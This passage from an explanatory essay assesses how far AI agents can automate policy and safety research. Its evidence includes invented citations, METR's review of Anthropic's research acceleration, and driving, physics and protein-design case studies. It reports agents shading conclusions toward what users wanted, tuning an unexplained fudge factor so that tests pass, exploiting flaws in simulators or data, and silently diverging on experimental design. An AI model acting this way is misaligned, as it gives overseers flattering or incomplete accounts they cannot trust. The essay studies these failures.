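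Claude Code was following its instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that agents distort their findings unprompted. The human teams didn't get that instruction, and they might also have complied. But policy researchers often work for ministries, companies or campaign groups that hope for a particular answer, and a busy official may read only the conclusion. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Pepinsky reports a similar problem without any such instruction. Claude Code wrote and ran analyses faster and better than Pepinsky could, but when it interpreted the results, it seemed to be guessing what Pepinsky wanted to hear.

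Better models may interpret results more carefully. Clients can also reduce the problem now by setting the rule for the verdict before the analysis starts and having someone else apply it.

### Invented sources

AI has already caused public embarrassment when used to gather sources, even though this sounds like the easiest of the six tasks. South Africa's government published a cabinet-approved draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, according to the African News Agency (2026). It withdrew the draft about two weeks later, after journalists questioned the references. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes an official explanation that AI-generated citations were the most plausible cause.

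If one reference in ten was fictitious, anyone who checked 20 at random would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one fictitious reference. No one stopped the draft over this problem when it went through the cabinet.

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attributed fake studies to real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases from official or quasi-official documents. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (Crosscheck, 2026) reports that a US judge found nonexistent citations behind a federal policy on teenage pregnancy, although a false citation doesn't prove that an AI wrote it.

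These cases don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many official documents AI helped to write without inventing anything. Invented sources are also fairly easy to prevent, because a program can look up every reference. Pepinsky also found real sources in AI-written text that didn't support the claims they were cited for. These are harder to catch because someone has to read the source, though AI can help with that too.

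### Whole policy studies

The University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project tests whether agents can produce a complete study of a policy, from finding public data to writing the paper. The project is appealing because most of the world's policies never get a rigorous evaluation (Big Muddy Blog, 2026). An AI judge compares two papers at a time without being told which one a person wrote.

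*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that the tournament had ranked 981 AI papers and 41 human ones by mid-April 2026. On the Elo scale used in chess, the AI papers averaged 1,263 and the human papers 1,743. With a gap of that size, the lower-rated side would normally win about 6% of the time. But the human papers came from leading economics journals, so this compares everything the agents produced with some of the best human work. The judge was also an AI, and stronger models have come out since.

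Zampa found that the AI papers scored higher on subjects that economists had already written a lot about. The human papers showed no such pattern, though there were too few of them to be sure. Part of the effect may come from the judge, which might give higher scores to papers on familiar subjects. If agents do depend on existing research, they should be weaker on AI audits than on, say, minimum wages. That disadvantage would shrink as people publish more on AI policy.

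### Why policy outcomes are poor feedback

To train an AI to judge what a rule would do, a developer would ideally let it propose thousands of rules and reward it for the ones that worked. But governments adopt few comparable rules, and the results take years to appear.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious AI accident happens in 10% of countries each year and that an audit rule would halve that risk. Researchers would need about 430 country-years of data with the rule and another 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. With ten countries in each group, collecting that data would take 43 years, and by then the rule would apply to very different AI systems. By contrast, agents working on flattery in a small language model can get a score after half an hour.

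A fair comparison is also hard to find. Countries that adopt an audit rule probably differ from those that don't, for instance in how worried their voters are about AI. And if a company sells the same model everywhere, an audit in one country may make the model safer in all of them. Researchers who compared the two groups of countries would then find no difference, even though the rule had worked.

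People also change their behaviour in response to a rule. Suppose a rule cuts the number of AI incidents from 100 a year to 80, but also raises the share that companies report from 20% to 60%. The number of reported incidents would rise from 20 to 48. If a developer rewarded an AI for reducing reported incidents, the AI would learn not to recommend this rule.

Even with perfect data, people may disagree about what counts as success. One supporter of an audit rule may want fewer accidents, while another wants to limit the power of the largest companies. In *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues argue that social science has no direct equivalent of an accuracy score, partly because researchers can measure its main concepts in several competing ways.

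Some evidence suggests that AI judgement of policy is biased. According to the newsletter The Commonplace, Donggyu Lee and colleagues used a benchmark called EconCausal and found that language models tend to predict that interventions work and are less accurate on politically contested questions. Developers could correct this for policies that economists have already studied, but they would have much less evidence to use for new kinds of AI law.

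For all these reasons, one of Anthropic's commitments is hard to assess. Its safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

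Nobody knows yet whether the threshold has made anyone safer. If Anthropic takes precautions because of it and no disaster follows, researchers can't tell whether the precautions prevented one, because they have no otherwise identical company without the threshold to compare. Anthropic also measures its own acceleration, so a threshold could give it a reason to prefer low estimates, whether or not it acts on that reason.

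### Other sources of feedback

Human policy experts get the same poor feedback. Someone who drafts laws for thirty years may see only a few clear results and learns mostly from history, court cases and the criticism of colleagues. AI can read much of this material, and developers can train it on experts' ratings of arguments. This is a good reason to expect AI to match human experts at judging rules, though people would struggle to tell whether it had surpassed them.

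Past data can supply some of the missing feedback. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) used agents to search for better ways of combining forecasts, and tested the results on held-out data after the search ended. But such a test needs plenty of past data, and most AI policies are too new to have any.

The Brookings commentary warns of "collective p-hacking" when data are scarce. If 200 researchers use agents to look for different effects in one data set, and none of the effects is real, about ten will still find a result that passes the usual 5% test. With cheap agents, this could happen in an afternoon, and those ten would be more likely to publish than the others.

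A team could also have AI agents play the companies, auditors and regulators affected by a draft rule, and run the simulation thousands of times. If the rule covers only "new models", for example, a simulated company might start calling every release an update. The team could confirm that loophole by rereading the draft, even if the simulated company was unrealistic. But a prediction of how many real companies would cheat would depend heavily on the simulation's realism. Simulations are therefore more useful for improving a draft than for deciding whether to adopt it.

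Forecasting contests also give quick scores, but an AI could learn from them to predict whether companies will hire auditors by June without learning whether the audits will prevent accidents.

Even without better feedback, AI can take over a large part of a policy researcher's work. A small team could compare audit laws from fifty countries, including those in languages nobody on the team reads, and write ten drafts in the time it once needed for one. The Brookings authors think agents may narrow the gap between researchers with large and small budgets. Agents could also narrow the gap between regulators and the companies they oversee, which often have far more money.

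### What METR needed to see inside Anthropic

Better analysis can't make up for data that a company keeps to itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI, which matters for almost any AI policy. If a law takes two years to pass and AI progress has doubled in speed, AI will change about as much before the law passes as it used to in four years.

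Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

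METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which on the simplest reading means that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader abilities is uncertain.

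To reach these conclusions, METR needed data that outsiders don't have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measures of progress in different stages of training, the computing power used for each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz points out that somebody who saw only the released models could argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same. That explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included.

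The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was misleading about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it said that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A language model that read only the public version could summarise it perfectly and still give its readers the wrong impression.

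METR's own readers face a similar problem, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. A government that wanted companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety would need this information.

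AI already helps with such assessments. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Better models could also find weak arguments in published reports. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey whose problems included its sample size and the framing of its questions. A language model could probably spot such faults if the report described the survey in enough detail, but no model could work out the redacted figures from the published ones.

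A company might let an AI evaluator read its confidential files, publish only the verdict, and then delete the evaluator's copy of the data. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but readers would have to accept the verdict without seeing the evidence, and they would want to know who built and ran the evaluator.

Anthropic says it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other AI developers. Withholding the information protects its business, but there is also a safety reason to do it, since faster progress elsewhere could make AI more dangerous. More capable models wouldn't remove the conflict between disclosure and these reasons for secrecy, and might make it worse by helping competitors do more with whatever the company disclosed.

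### Access, interviews and agreement

METR got its access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic instead. Congress can demand documents that a company would prefer to keep private. A more capable AI would not have that power unless the law gave it to the AI's user.

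Interviews also depend on consent. An AI can prepare good questions and follow up on vague answers, but an official who would tell a trusted colleague that a rule is unenforceable may not say so to a system that records every word. This limit could weaken if people become more comfortable with AI interviewers, and some may even prefer them. Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues warn that agents that collect data by themselves might bypass ethics reviews or approach vulnerable people inappropriately. They cite evidence that language models miss ethical problems that human reviewers notice.

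Using a company's own AI to help regulate that company also raises a question of trust. METR disclosed that one of its team members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. If an auditor relied on Claude to assess Anthropic, people could reasonably ask for a similar check, such as repeating the analysis with another developer's model, even if there was no sign that Claude favoured its maker.

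The team needs people who can make binding commitments to win agreement on the audit rule. An AI could predict each side's objections and suggest a compromise, perhaps better than a human mediator. But a company has to agree to admit the auditors, and a minister has to answer to parliament for the result. People could authorise AI agents to make some of these commitments, but that would be a political decision, however capable the agents were.

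Some of the delay in making policy is also deliberate. South Africa gave the public two months to comment on its draft AI policy. AI could summarise the comments in an afternoon, but people would still need time to read the draft, discuss it and decide whether to object.

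## Whether the method carries over to AI systems that are not language models

Safety work on non-language systems should suit AI agents better than governance research does, because an engineer can run a driving system or a robot controller thousands of times in a simulator, while nobody can repeatedly test a country's AI law. How much better depends on the system and on how much of the work has to happen outside the computer.

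### How these systems differ from language models

Language models all take in and produce text, so researchers can use the same tools on most of them. Software that trains one small chatbot will usually train another, and a flattery test works on any model that can answer questions. Other AI systems share no common format. A robot arm may take in camera images and joint positions and output motor commands, while a game-playing agent may see only the state of a board. A test written for one usually won't work on the other, so researchers have to build much more before their first experiment.

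Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values may end with very different scores, so an agent has to repeat its runs to tell an improvement from luck. Suppose a new method raises the average score by 10 points. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs of each method give at least an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an 80% chance requires about 63 runs of each.

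Some harm is also hard to detect from the records an agent can read. When a chatbot flatters a user, the flattery appears in the transcript, where a second language model can grade it. A robot arm's log is mostly positions and forces. A movement that is harmless in an empty room can break someone's wrist if a hand is in the way, so a monitor needs data on where people were and how hard the arm touched them. Cameras and touch sensors can supply some of this. But a controller trained only to move an arm doesn't write down its reasoning, whereas the agents in the study of ten alignment failures often recorded what they were doing when they cheated.

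A protein model is closer to a language model. It can work with strings of letters, each standing for an amino acid in a protein, and an agent can copy and retrain it at will. But its outputs describe molecules, and a laboratory has to make a molecule to find out whether it works.

### Attempts in 48 hours

In the study of ten alignment failures, a training run took about half an hour and the agents had up to 48 hours. One agent training one model at a time could therefore fit in at most

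48 hours / 0.5 hours per run = 96 runs

The actual number was lower because an agent also has to write code and wait for the tests. Five agents tried about 150 methods in total, roughly 30 each.

If every attempt instead needs a week-long trial in a laboratory or on a test track, an agent cannot complete even one in 48 hours. Running 96 such trials one after another would take almost two years.

A laboratory can run many trials at once, but the agent can't use the result of one to choose the others. If the laboratory tests 96 proteins in the same week, the agent has to choose all 96 before it sees any results. If a good method takes 20 rounds of correction, an agent working on a small language model could complete them in 10 hours of training, while one that waits for the laboratory needs 20 weeks. A more capable agent might need fewer rounds, but each would still take a week.

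### How far a car has to drive

Some safety questions take years to answer because the harm is rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving a mile without a death is then 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For a car exactly as deadly as a human driver, F is 1.09 / 100,000,000. The developer has to choose n so large that such a car would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without killing anybody:

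(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The top of the fraction is about −3.0. For a very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

n ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

If a developer's self-driving cars cover about 275 million miles without a death, the developer can say with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

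The figure of 275 million miles assumes that no one dies during the test. If one person dies, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The test is designed so that a car only as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing, but even a car with a tenth of the human death rate would complete 275 million miles without a death only about 74% of the time. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

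More frequent events need much less driving. With the human rates that Kalra and Paddock use, the same formula gives:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at the driverless taxi company Waymo, used injuries in this way. Over 7.14 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had about three crashes with a reported injury, or 0.41 per million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles. That range is wide, but it already rules out a very dangerous car. Cars as deadly as human drivers would kill 0.08 people on average over the same distance, so a record without deaths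 would have been almost no evidence of safety.

Using injuries as a proxy for deaths could be misleading. A driving system might avoid nearly all minor collisions but have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes at high speed.

A bigger fleet would save time, since ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But if the cars turned out to be ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people in that time. The miles are also evidence only about the version of the software that drove them. If an agent improved the driving system every night, engineers would have to restart the count every morning unless they could show that the change did not affect safety.

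### What a simulator leaves out

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone and will need other methods. Simulation is the obvious one, but its scores reflect safety only to the extent that the simulator accurately reproduces real driving conditions.

A braking car is a simple example of how this can go wrong. Its stopping distance is v² / (2µg), where v is its speed, µ is the grip between tyre and road, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 54 km/h (15 metres per second), the car stops in about 16 metres if the grip is 0.7 and about 29 metres if it is 0.4.

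Suppose the simulator sets the road's grip to 0.7 everywhere, but the real road is wet and its grip is 0.4. An agent trying to give passengers a smoother ride finds that the car can wait until an obstacle is 17 metres away before braking. The car never hits anything in the simulator, even over millions of runs. On the wet road, it would hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h.

A person who tuned the brakes by hand might never have come that close to the limit. An agent that tries hundreds of settings is likely to find some that score well because of the simulator's mistakes. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment similarly exploited patterns in their data.

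Engineers can reduce this risk by varying the grip from one simulated drive to the next, so that only cautious braking scores well. They can also vary rain, sensor faults and pedestrians' behaviour. But they can vary only what they have thought to include, and they need measurements from real roads to know how far to vary it. They also need to hold out some real trials to test whether gains in the simulator carry over.

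### Four research projects by AI

There is some direct evidence on how well AI carries out research on non-language systems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI produce a machine-learning paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and judged the results. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the papers. All three models date from 2025.

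Three projects concerned non-language systems, and all three failed. One was in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI players learn together. It aimed to help players of the cooperative card game Hanabi work with partners they had never met. Claude Code kept going back to an abandoned version of the game software, even after repeated failures and instructions to use another. It also tried to fit the whole project into one file and produced something it described in its notes as a skeleton.

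The other two concerned world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change so that an AI can plan ahead. In the first, the planned method was so slow that training finished less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and Claude Code replaced it with a simpler one. The test was also too easy to distinguish the new system from the one it was supposed to beat, because both avoided every catastrophe. In the second, the plan was to train on recorded data, but the system it built on has to learn by interacting with its environment.

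The successful project tried to detect jailbreaks of language models by giving a model the same prompt several times and treating widely varying answers as a sign of a jailbreak. This didn't work well. According to the AI's paper, a well-trained model refuses in nearly the same words each time, so its answers look consistent and the detector classifies the prompt as safe. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one.

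One success on language models and three failures elsewhere are only weak evidence that the method doesn't carry over. If the subject made no difference and exactly one of the four projects was going to succeed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the one on language models. Three failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, by the usual 95% standard.

The jailbreak project also differed from the others in that it only had to collect and analyse answers, while they had to train complicated systems. That may have mattered more than whether the subject was language. At least two of the failed projects used an early version of the set-up that tested a single hypothesis. Trehan and Chopra later replaced that version because one small error could make a whole project fail. They list the tiny sample among their study's limits, and note that they didn't make several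 attempts at each idea and keep the best.

The other reason for caution is the age of the models tested. Trehan and Chopra cite an estimate that the best agent of November 2025 could finish tasks about 2 hours 40 minutes long half the time. By autumn 2026, OpenAI reported that its system could do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Newer models may well avoid several of the failures, such as using outdated software or treating a slow training run as an error.

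### Five tasks in ResearchGym

A fairer comparison would give the same agent language and non-language tasks under the same conditions. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) came close to this in *ResearchGym*. They took five well-regarded papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method, and left the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had improved on. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the older ones. It ran on GPT-5 and had three attempts per task, each with a limit of 12 hours and $10.

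The scores below are fractions of the original paper's result, so 1 means the agent matched it. Only the first task is purely about language. In the "Given the idea" column, the agent received a short description of the missing method. The last column shows scores for OpenAI's Codex, which ran on the newer GPT-5.2-Codex with more time and money.

| Task | Best older method | Agent's average | Agent's best | Given the idea | Codex |
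|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing materials-science text | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning on simulated bodies | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Matching images with text | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result | 0.17 |

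These results show no clear divide between language and other subjects. The agent did worst on reinforcement learning and second worst on the language task. Its only win in 15 attempts was on time series, where it beat the original paper by 27% on one measure and fell 13% short on the other. Codex did about equally well on language and reinforcement learning, and worst on time series.

The averages are also very unreliable. The language score is low mainly because two of the three attempts produced no valid result and counted as zero. With only three attempts per task and scores that vary this much, even a large difference between subjects could be due to chance.

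In the experiment with hints, the agent did much better on the language task when it was given the idea, but worse on the reinforcement learning task. There it reached about 2% of the original paper's score, although its plan described the idea correctly. The method needed a second model to generate extra practice data, and the agent never got that model to produce any. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that, across the tasks, carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one.

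Some of the problems arose while the agent was waiting for results. In one reinforcement-learning attempt, it checked a training job more than 55 times without noticing that the job had stalled. In another, it started three jobs at once, saw that their logs were empty, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Long, unpredictable training makes such mistakes more likely, but a program that reported whether each job was still progressing would prevent many of them.

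The agent also proposed variations on the same method, usually under a new name, in every one of more than 20 attempts at the task on learning new categories. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment, which studied language models, settled on similar ideas too until people gave them different starting points, so this weakness didn't depend on the kind of system being studied.

### Biological models and designed proteins

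Evidence from biology points in the other direction. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that agents' skill at building language models transfers readily to biological AI models, because building either kind is machine-learning engineering. In their test, an AI engineer with no background in biology used Claude Code to modify an existing biological model in a weekend, though the agent needed help at several points. A specialist had needed several weeks for similar work, but didn't have some code that other researchers published later.

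An outside test had similar results. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model, which was released to selected organisations in June 2026, excels at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows.

These findings are encouraging but also worrying, because the same assistance that could help a safety researcher study a biological model's faults could also help somebody else make the model more dangerous. Righetti and colleagues therefore want AI developers to test for this risk before they release a coding agent.

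They also think that data may limit progress more than programming does. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The collection of known protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Agents can reduce the cost of training further, but they can do much less about the cost of collecting data.

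In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task that usually requires specialised models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6.2 first designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then worked out an amino acid sequence for each shape and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target.

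The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%. The gap between that and GPT-6.2's 10.9% is too big to be chance, but the two figures come from separate studies, and success rates depend on which targets researchers pick and how strictly they filter the designs. GPT-6.2's figure also partly reflects the specialised models that supplied the sequences.

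In a second experiment, the task was to rewrite parts of working proteins. Of 182 new versions of the binding regions of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), 128 (70%) still attached to their targets. Of 272 new versions of pieces of five antibody drugs, 179 (66%) did.

OpenAI also tested designs by computer alone. On a benchmark called MotifBench, 43.7% of the designs by its latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than RFdiffusion. It is uncertain how much these scores mean. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, an earlier article about a different protein model, OpenAI wrote that computer-only tests of such models are often of limited value because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

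The laboratory results are good evidence that language models can do skilled technical work on something very unlike language. They are weaker evidence about safety research, because researchers can judge success at getting a protein to attach to its target by measuring the result. A protein that attaches perfectly can still be toxic or do nothing useful in a patient, and finding that out takes much longer.

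The study also shows how little feedback laboratory work provides. OpenAI and its partner Onava completed two rounds of tests, while an agent training small language models could have completed dozens in two days. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) said that AI had made slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on real laboratory work.

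### A physicist's 57 sessions with Claude

Agents also struggle with some scientific work done entirely on a computer, so physical trials can't explain every difficulty. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions in April 2026. The task was to write a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program already did the same calculation, so the agent could check its numbers against correct ones at any time.

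Nguyen recorded 15 problems. The agent solved 10 by itself, mostly errors in units, coefficients or copied formulas. Two more went faster after Nguyen pointed out that a number was the wrong size, and the other three needed a physicist.

The most time-consuming of these came from a wrong design. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the positions of galaxies, and the galaxies' motions blur it. The agent had written the program as if the blurring were equal in every direction, but in the measurements the program was meant to predict, it is stronger along the line of sight. Adjusting the coefficients could not fix this, but the agent spent 33 sessions trying, and each change improved one result while making another worse. The errors ranged from 8% to 86%.

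Nguyen then told the agent that the design itself might be wrong and asked it to reconsider. The agent reaffirmed the design and continued. When Nguyen pointed out that the blurring depends on direction, the agent rebuilt the program in a single session and the errors fell to 1–2%. The agent had read the relevant part of the established program dozens of sessions earlier but hadn't connected it with the failing tests.

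Two results were still slightly off. The agent tried different values for an extra multiplier, found that 0.27 brought every error below 1%, and saved the program with all its tests passing. Nguyen asked what 0.27 stood for in the theory, but it had no theoretical meaning. The agent had tuned it to one set of assumptions about the universe, and it would have given wrong predictions under any other. Nguyen's written rules banned "fudge factors", but the agent hadn't recognised the multiplier as one. The correct formula took three lines of code and needed no tuned numbers.

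This is the most worrying of the three problems for safety research because the score did not reveal it. A robot controller with a similar patch could pass every test in its simulator and fail in a different building. Nguyen suggests that an agent could automatically test the program under many different conditions and set every tuned number to an extreme value to see what breaks. Once set up, neither defence would need a physicist.

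Nguyen thinks the design of the supervision mattered more than the model's ability, and doubts that larger models alone would solve the problem. One project can't establish that. It wasn't repeated with a stronger model, and Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record contains no cases where the agent was right and the physicist wrong. Nguyen also expects predicting protein structures to need less of this supervision, because people there want only correct numbers.

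Other physics projects went more smoothly. *spectroxide* (2026) describes a program that calculates small distortions in the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude Code wrote the first version, about 5,600 lines with 101 tests, in about 21 hours of active work. People supplied only general directions and key references, although a longer round of checks followed. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each completed a seven-step search for signals in simulated data and reached similar results. But where the instructions were ambiguous, the two agents ended up with different experimental designs without reporting this, and a person who read only the results might not have noticed.

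### Which limits better tools would remove

Some of these limits come from the systems themselves and would remain even with better agents and software, while others exist because nobody has yet built what the agents need.

| Limit | Where it mainly comes from | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Few shared tools | Missing tools | Common formats and tests, which agents can help write |
| Unstable training | The system, partly | More computing power for repeated runs; steadier training methods |
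| Simulators that differ from the world | Both | Measurements from real roads, homes and laboratories |
| Slow physical trials | The system | Automated laboratories and more trials side by side |
| Very rare harm | The system | More frequent warning signs, such as injuries; larger fleets, at some risk |
| Harm that logs don't show | Missing tools, mostly | Sensors, and monitors that people have tested on known accidents |
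| Right numbers for the wrong reasons | The agents' judgement | Tests under varied conditions; expert questions |

The missing tools are probably the easiest to supply, because agents are best at writing software. In a few weeks, a team might have agents connect a dozen robot simulators to one scoring program, add a monitor that detects stalled training, and write thousands of test scenes. Much of what went wrong in *ResearchGym* and in Trehan and Chopra's projects was of this kind. If agents can supply these tools, experiments inside simulators could become nearly as easy to automate as experiments on language models.

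Slow trials are harder to speed up. A laboratory robot that works through the night can remove the delays between the steps of an experiment, but cells that take five days to grow will still take five days. Speeding up the measurement of rare harm is harder still. Even if agents built an excellent set of driving tests this month, 100 cars would still need 12.5 years to confirm the death rate on the road.

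Simulators fall in between. Agents can improve one quickly if they have real measurements to compare it with, and each crash or near miss on the road can reveal something the simulator left out. The more often a simulator has correctly predicted what happened on real roads, the more reason engineers have to trust it in place of some road tests. For the rarest accidents, though, there may be only a handful of real cases to check it against.
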